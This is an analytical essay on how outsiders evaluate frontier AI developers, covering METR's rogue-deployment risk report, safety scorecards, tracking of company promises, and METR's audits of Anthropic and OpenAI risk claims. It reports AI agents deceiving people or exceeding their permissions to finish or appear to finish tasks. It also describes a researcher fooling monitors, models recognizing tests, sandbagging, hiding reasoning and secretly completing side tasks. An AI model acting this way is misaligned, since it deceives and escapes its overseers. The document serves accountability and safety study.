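Both scores are informative. The higher one shows what OpenAI's model can do with OpenAI's software, which matters to a government worried about dangerous abilities because an attacker could use the same software. But it is misleading to compare that score with a competitor's score from the Standard harness. To compare the best that each company can offer, the foundation would have to give every competitor the same chance to supply its own features and report those results separately.

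METR and the ARC Prize Foundation published the alternative results for Sol and Astra, so readers can see how much the results depend on the choice. Within a company, far fewer people can check such choices.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report applied the same set of questions to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether the AI agents each company used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

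Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it acts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its capabilities were advancing.

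METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. It described this as a courtesy and did not ask for their approval, but it made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies used their agents. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents did best where progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program, and could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

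To assess motive, METR rated each incident it collected by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its instructions and how much it tried to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The best models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors could read that reasoning. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but they varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately, so METR concluded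 that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this second conclusion to weaken substantially in the following months.

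### The terms the companies received

None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on its earlier agreements, under which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. But companies still had such rights over some of METR's later work. In June, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In both cases, METR wrote that the company's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

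The Frontier Risk Report involved other concessions to companies. A company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact that information or have METR present it without naming the company. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. METR said companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details without the report mentioning those redactions.

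METR said that its need to stay on good terms with the companies had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. It also wrote that it had tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety".

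A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which was probably true in early 2026. But METR was still able to publish an unwelcome finding under the pilot's terms. All four companies remained in a report in which METR said their agents might plausibly go rogue on a small scale.

### What a reader can infer when companies may leave unseen

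METR wrote the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures, and a company could leave until it gave that approval. So a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to stay. It could keep itself out of the public report by leaving, but it couldn't block the report.

Suppose ten companies join such a pilot, and the private reports show serious weaknesses at four of them. If two of those four leave, the public report covers eight companies, two of them with serious weaknesses. A reader would see a rate of 25% when the real one was 40%. Every sentence in the report could be accurate, but the reader could not correct the figure without knowing how many companies had started.

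If METR had named the participants at the start, people would have asked what any company that left was hiding, so a company with merely average results would have done better to stay. When a company leaves silently, outsiders can't distinguish it from one that METR never invited, so they don't know to ask why it left.

Nothing in METR's account indicates that any company left. But readers can learn almost nothing from a company's absence from the report. METR names Amazon as a past partner in pilots of frontier risk assessment and xAI as a company that has given it access to models, yet neither is among the four participants. Amazon's pilot may well have been a separate project, and METR may never have asked xAI. An outsider can't tell, so it would be unfair to hold the absence against either company.

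The report supports firmer conclusions about the four companies that stayed. METR stated an upper limit on what the internal agents could do, and if that limit holds for the whole group, it holds for each company, including the one with the weakest safeguards. But the finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is about the group, so it could be true because of all four companies or mainly because of one. Apart from the upper limit, the report therefore does very little to help a reader decide whether to worry about Google more than Meta.

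The upper limit applies only to companies in the group, not to the whole industry. Selection could matter a great deal, because a company with poor monitoring would have had the most reason to stay out.

The silent exit has a reasonable defense. METR was asking competitors to show an outsider their most capable unreleased models, under an unprecedented process, for a report they could not stop. Some might never have joined without an easy way to withdraw. METR described the pilot as a step toward an approach that others could repeat and wrote that it was not designed to provide robust accountability. The terms make sense as concessions for a first attempt, but they would be much harder to justify after several rounds.

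### Can closed access and open ranking go together?

In the pilot, METR gathered much of the evidence needed to judge which developer's monitoring would most quickly catch an agent sabotaging company code. It publicly reported that the monitoring systems varied in quality but did not rank them.

The companies' incentives explain part of this. If companies can leave a ranking and each thinks it might come last, the weakest has good reason to leave first. Another company is then in last place and has the same incentive. A voluntary ranking could end up comparing only the companies that were confident of doing well.

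Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss of control is too young for much of the "verifying" and "auditing" that people now ask of outsiders. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, a ranking of companies on this risk would look far more precise than the evidence behind it, even if every company took part.

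Ranking companies by their number of known incidents could mislead, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more misbehavior than one that barely looks. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR treated the problems that OpenAI had found and shared as a somewhat reassuring sign, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. Sharing those problems would have lowered OpenAI's position in a ranking by incident count.

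Redactions create the same problem. If one company lets METR describe a weakness in its monitoring and another has a similar description removed, readers will learn only about the first company's weakness. Comparing companies fairly would require all of them to accept the same disclosure rules, just as comparing models fairly requires testing them on the same tasks.

A company that is assessed before its competitors risks being misjudged, as METR's estimate of the acceleration inside Anthropic illustrates. News reports set the estimate, a rough doubling, beside the chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. METR has not published an equivalent assessment of Google or OpenAI. A casual reader could easily conclude that Anthropic is accelerating the most, when it may only be the company that opened its records.

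METR measured the speedup on Anthropic's own version of a capability index, so a similar number from OpenAI would not be directly comparable unless METR used a common scale. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but he defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason would apply even more strongly to a report that compared several companies' methods.

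METR has also begun to gather evidence for comparing two monitoring systems. In March 2026, it published the results of a three-week attack by one of its researchers on part of Anthropic's system. In October, it published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's system by a METR employee and a Redwood employee. METR reported new vulnerabilities in both, but these results don't show which system is better, because the teams and dates differed and attackers may find more vulnerabilities where a company gives them better access. To rank the two, METR would need to send the same people to both companies with the same list of attacks, amount of time and level of access.

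Still, some combinations of access and comparison look feasible. An evaluator can base its rankings on public information and use its private access only to assess each company separately. METR already does roughly this. It charts time horizons for public models, and even under its agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol it could publish anything that depended only on public information. However, the public ranking covers what models can do and leaves out how well companies control them. Outside groups can partly fill that gap with scorecards of published safety practices.

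An evaluator could also set a minimum standard and publish, by name, which companies meet it. All of them can pass, so no company has to come last. This would reveal less than a ranking, but a government may care more about whether a company's monitoring is good enough than about whether it is second or third best. The difficulty, as in Cotra's point about methods, is writing a standard that a company can't meet by training its models to pass the test.

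Comparing how open the companies are is probably the easiest place to start. An evaluator could publish a table showing which companies gave access and to what, which refused, and which redacted important material. METR has moved in this direction. In October it proposed that developers be transparent about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that, for its November work, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. If all companies accepted that rule and a public list of participants, readers could draw their own conclusions from a refusal.

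A full ranking based on confidential evidence would require companies to commit before they knew the results and to give up the option of leaving quietly. They could bind themselves by a joint agreement, or a law could require them to take part. The evaluator could also give the complete ranking to a government and publish a less detailed version. Under purely voluntary terms like those of the pilot, deep access and a public ranking don't seem compatible, because any company that dislikes its place can leave.

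### Whether a second round has begun

In May 2026, METR tentatively planned to run a similar process late in the year. On November 20, METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed two risk assessment exercises, one from February to March and one from August to October. The dates of the second match those of METR's work on acceleration at Anthropic, which covered about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. So the second exercise was probably an assessment of one company rather than a repeat of the pilot.

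METR's other new commitments also each concern a single company. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees' access. METR's November agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz describes it, covers only OpenAI.

By late November there was no public sign that a second round with all four companies had started, but that is only weak evidence that it hadn't. METR published the first report two months after the assessment period ended. If it offered the same terms again, a company could join a second round and leave before outsiders knew the round existed.

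## Scoring safety practices and tracking promises

An outside group doesn't need a company's permission to grade what the company has published about its safety practices, or to check whether it kept its promises. A company that dislikes its grade can't withdraw from the comparison. But the graders see little beyond what the companies and the press have made public.

### How to build a scorecard

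The people making a scorecard first choose indicators, which are specific questions to ask about every company, such as whether it has a whistleblowing policy. They collect evidence from system cards, policies, research papers and news reports, and may survey the companies to fill the gaps. Graders turn the evidence into scores. A formula then combines the scores into a final grade, using weights that set how much each indicator counts.

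The weights given to different indicators can change which company ranks first. Suppose two companies get scores from 0 to 4 for testing, governance and incident reporting. Company A scores 4, 2 and 1, and company B scores 2, 3 and 3. If the indicators count equally, B leads by 2.67 to 2.33. A grader who cares most about testing might use weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and then A leads by 3.0 to 2.4.

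If the other two indicators share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever testing counts for more than three sevenths (about 43%) of the total. Publishing that threshold would show readers how much the ranking depends on a debatable choice. The weights can change the ranking unless one company does at least as well as the other on every indicator.

### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

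- risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities
- current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards
- existential safety, or plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

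The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Most of the graders are university researchers in machine learning or AI governance, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise, using absolute standards rather than a curve. The institute set no weights within a domain, so each grader decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the graders' marks for each domain and then averaged the domain scores. Existential safety, which has four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, which has ten.

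| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
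| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Anthropic led in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI was slightly ahead, so almost any weighting of the domains would leave Anthropic first. Other results are less robust. If one of five graders in a domain raised a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.03. That is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, or to lift OpenAI over the apparent C+ boundary of 2.3. One sentence in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, although the tables give it a C.

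Readers can't tell how closely the graders agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could mean that every grader gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. The graders' published comments help a little. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower.

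The graders were harshest on existential safety, where they found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies. They also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. xAI received a failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

Since the December 2025 edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Part of these changes may come from the method, because the institute had added the indicators on incidents and military use, and xAI had stopped answering the survey.

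Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times". That doesn't answer the objection, which has some merit because a developer can't easily stop people from removing safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the index has an indicator for that. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and it had published neither.

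### SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, focuses more narrowly on what a company's safety framework commits it to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework receives between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Unlike the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI fixes its weights in advance and publishes them, along with the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a judgment can change it and recalculate the result.

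Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately ambitious, but a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 51%.

SaferAI scored Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute had DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release, while DeepMind's relied more on discretionary phrases. The Future of Life Institute also counts factors such as safety research, which SaferAI leaves out, in effect giving them a weight of zero.

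G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, placed third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework. A company that takes advice from the people who designed a test will probably do well on it even if the graders aren't lenient, so G42's score is less useful as evidence of how the company would have done by itself.

SaferAI's first ratings, which TIME covered in October 2024 in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024), also drew on system cards and research papers. SaferAI later dropped these sources, partly because they might have given an unfair advantage to large companies, which publish more. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a new round, SaferAI had moved to the 65 criteria. It updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the scores above are out of date. They are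 also based on a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

AI Lab Watch was an earlier scorecard, run by Zach Stein-Perlman and last updated in September 2025, that gave companies a percentage in each of several categories. In a July 2025 version, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave DeepMind 26% and Anthropic 14% for planning for dangerous capabilities, but gave DeepMind 13% and Anthropic 35% for sharing information about risks. This is a real case of the problem with companies A and B, since which company ranks higher depends on which category counts for more.

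These scorecards are not fully independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its domain on safety frameworks and consulted SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading. It also drew on Stein-Perlman's list of published safety research. So when the institute and SaferAI both rate Anthropic's framework the best, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately.

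### Checking whether a company kept a promise

A scorecard rates a company against the graders' standards. Someone who tracks promises holds the company to its own.

The tracker first copies the promise's exact wording, with the document's date and version number, because companies often revise these documents. The tracker next writes down what would count as a breach, preferably before anyone suspects one, which makes it harder to reinterpret the promise later to fit what the company did. The tracker then looks for evidence and asks the company for a reply, which may reveal a safeguard that outsiders didn't know about or a different reading of the text.

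METR has done much of the work of excerpting companies' safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes twelve companies' frameworks under nine headings, though it gives version numbers for only three of the frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. All twelve addressed accountability.

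METR recorded whether each element was present but didn't score how strong it was. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the same twelve companies a zero for involving internal auditors, even though METR could list all of them as having a provision on accountability.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish a safety framework, and METR counts four more that joined later. This promise is easy to track because a company either has published a framework or hasn't. Twelve had done so by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). That leaves two of the twenty signatories unaccounted for. A careful tracker would find out which companies they are and whether they had published something that METR and SaferAI don't count as a framework.

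Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026. Its graders gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing safety commitments, although one grader dismissed these commitments as "generic". A company that signs and does nothing can thus score slightly higher than one that never signed. Tracking promises separately would show that the company that signed did not keep its promise.

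Tracking promises gets harder once a framework exists. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the equivalent of a system card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, published in August.

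The August version has no trace of the thresholds, so a tracker would need a saved copy of the draft to show that xAI removed them soon after its model had passed them. The removal may not be a breach, since a company can reasonably say that a draft doesn't bind it. But readers should know about it when they judge how much weight to give xAI's later thresholds.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

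In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation mattered legally because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to the Midas Project, GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level, but OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

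OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had tried to clarify the point. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for long periods without human help.

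So the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, which determines what evidence an outsider needs. On the Midas Project's reading, the outsider needs to know whether the model reached the high-risk level and whether the safeguards were in place. On OpenAI's reading, the outsider must also find out how well the model works by itself over long periods, and OpenAI has the best evidence on that.

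A promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favor on the day it releases the model, though OpenAI can fairly argue that it knows what it meant when it wrote the framework. The complaint was an allegation, and OpenAI's admission of ambiguity neither proves nor refutes it. A tracker could reasonably list the case as disputed and explain what would count as a breach under each reading. OpenAI could avoid another such dispute by adding the clarification to the framework well before it releases a model to which it applies.

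### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

Anthropic changed the text of its best-known promise. Earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the commitment to pause. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, analyzed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Some of the old requirements, including the demanding RAND Security Level 4 standard, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that certain commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If it kept them alone, it might fall behind, which it thought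 would be bad for safety. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections.

Anthropic would have broken its promise if it had reached a new level without the required protections and carried on while the old version was in force. GovAI describes no such event. A tracker should therefore record that Anthropic withdrew the promise on February 24 and judge Anthropic's earlier actions by the old text.

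The practical loss is much the same for someone who was relying on the pause. A promise to pause matters most when the company would lose a lot by pausing. If the company can rewrite the promise before then, outsiders have less assurance than they seemed to have. One of the Future of Life Institute's graders wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic has a serious argument that if the most careful company stops and its rivals don't, the most capable models may end up with the companies that take the fewest precautions. But this risk was foreseeable in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because it had competitors then too. If every company waits for the others to pause, none will. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned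 their pledges to pause. OpenAI's updated framework, for example, lets it adjust requirements depending on what competitors do.

Such conditions also make a promise harder to track. Outsiders could in principle have checked the old pledge with evidence about Anthropic alone. To check one that depends on competitors, they would also need to know what those competitors can do and how well they protect their models.

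Keeping the record up to date takes steady work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 2, just over five weeks after version 3.0. The policy at least includes a dated list of versions. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and argue that outsiders need both a log of changes and the reasons for them. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

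### Do scorecards measure disclosure or safety?

Critics of scorecards object that a company can raise its grade by publishing more, without becoming safer. A good deal of evidence supports them. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index got a higher grade for information sharing than for existential safety. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about its practices. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

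Safety scores depend heavily on how graders treat missing evidence. Suppose a company scores 3 on two indicators and discloses a weak practice that earns it a 1 on a third. Its average is 2.33. A second company also scores 3 on the first two indicators but discloses nothing about the third. If graders count the missing evidence as a zero, the second company averages 2.0 and ranks below the first. If they leave the indicator out, it averages 3.0, and the first company would have scored higher by not disclosing its weak practice. Under either rule, readers can't tell from the average how safe the second company is.

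SaferAI defends the first approach. Stelling and colleagues admit that a company with strong but undocumented practices could score below one with weaker practices and better documentation. But they argue that their criteria cover things a company should document publicly, because a framework is supposed to let others hold the company to account. On this view, a low score means that the framework, as written, describes inadequate risk management.

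I find no flaw in that reply as a defense of rating frameworks, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the highest-scoring company is the safest.

 

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models labels its scores as measures of transparency, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for evidence that a developer's models are safe. In its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, graders award points for individual disclosures. Anthropic earned one for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out.

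The AI Safety Index also includes some evidence that companies don't control. Graders scored the domain on current harms using outside benchmarks, lawsuits and news reports, so xAI could not have avoided its F there by writing a better policy. But benchmarks cover few of the harms that people suffer, and the institute advises treating these benchmarks as a minimum.

Disclosure is valuable because it gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI revealed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. The graders were able to criticize this delay only because OpenAI disclosed it. The Future of Life Institute hopes that visible comparisons will pressure companies to improve. The evidence so far is mixed. Meta's grade rose in 2026, but four companies' grades fell and the leading developers weakened their pledges.

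A scorecard can show that a company has made no commitment, or that its commitment is too vague to test. It provides much weaker evidence that a company follows detailed commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent auditing, outsiders can't tell a careful company that publishes little from a careless one that publishes a lot. An auditor could tell them apart, but only with access to confidential evidence.

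## Checking a developer's safety claims

In a claim audit, an outside auditor checks whether the evidence supports a developer's specific safety claim. The developer writes down its conclusion and the argument for it, and the auditor looks for places where the argument fails. METR lists six such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. Five reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and one reviewed tests that OpenAI ran on its open model gpt-oss-120b.

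### A claim audit, step by step

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) claimed that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report, its first of this kind, as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks.

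METR began by breaking the claim into parts. Anthropic had listed nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or distorting decisions inside a government. It gave three general reasons to think Claude Opus 4 wouldn't succeed at any of them: the model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

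The auditor then asks what would have to be true for each reason to hold. Anthropic's point about hidden reasoning, for example, holds only if the model's written reasoning is a fair record of how it reached its answer. If Anthropic had penalized the model in training for writing down bad intentions, the model might have learned to leave them out. METR put assumptions like this into an "assurance checklist" and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Another item was that nobody had trained the model to score lower on tests of the abilities that Anthropic's safety policy covers.

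The reviewer then asks for evidence. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that the model was below a threshold for autonomy. It also allowed METR to ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen in an early version of the model.

Verification probably produced the most useful result. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake.

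Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees privately who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, so that it could compare the two accounts. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and though it found no substantial inconsistency, one employee can't know everything on the list. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, a figure that helped rule out a sudden jump in ability.

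The auditor also looks for threats that the developer missed. METR's main objection was that the model might be misaligned in an "instinctual" way, without needing to write out a plan. Training might similarly have taught it to recognize tests without reasoning about them, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence about its goals. METR also said Anthropic had paid too little attention to the possibility that a model could slow safety research by steering a team toward the wrong projects.

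Finally, METR published a separate judgment on each part of the argument. It rated the evidence and the reasoning, said whether it agreed, and classed each objection as minor, significant or critical, meaning likely to overturn the main conclusion. METR raised no critical objections and agreed that the risk was very low. It also checked Anthropic's redactions and found them justified on balance. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned the computation estimate and the differences between models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public report what it had withheld.

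The published review contained nine minor and three significant objections, down from 17 minor and six significant ones in an earlier draft. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in between. This improved the report, but readers saw a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first submitted. In 2026, METR started to publish two versions of some reviews, one of the report as submitted and one that allowed for expected corrections. It told readers to rely on the first version.

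### Reviewing a method under OpenAI's limits

OpenAI planned to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone would be able to retrain it. OpenAI confirmed that the default model was below the "High" capability thresholds in its safety framework. Its staff also retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to learn what a malicious person could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the retrained versions did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which was also below High.

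METR (2025) reviewed the method while OpenAI could still change it. It saw a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. OpenAI would consider only recommendations about better tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days.

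METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in biology protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a higher score might have decided whether a model counted as High. OpenAI fixed flaws that had inflated the scores, reran every model, and added protocols with planted errors to the retraining data.

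METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations. The exception was a request for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. METR could therefore say that the tests had improved, but not whether the results were low enough. It didn't judge whether the model should be released, which was outside the review's scope.

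OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. It considered drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the paper's draft and published versions. The reference was in METR's discussion of the missing criteria, the one urgent point that remained unresolved, so readers can't tell what OpenAI changed there.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

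In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again accepted a claim of "very low but not negligible" risk, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had shown METR the five passages it redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR was less comfortable with the argument than the year before. It was "uncertain" whether Anthropic's alignment tests could catch a model that was hiding its goals, because the model might recognize the tests and because METR knew of mild misbehavior they had missed. It also objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, mainly a small survey of employees.

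Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less skilled than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

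METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, although a 45% chance is not reassuring. The survey's title named the threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

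Five employees first gave an answer that implied higher risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and wrote in its report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Following up only with them could bias the results, although METR, which saw only summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and METR expected it to correct the report.

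METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate AI research, but progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. METR (2026) acknowledged that the March verdict was also based partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

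METR reasonably used everything it knew, but evidence from public use exists only after a release. An auditor of a model that a company hasn't released yet, or uses only internally, would have to rely much more on the developer's own argument, which METR had found inadequate. The February report didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model for which the question was more pressing.

### What METR found in the private version

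Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed the sections on both risks, but its access differed greatly between the two.

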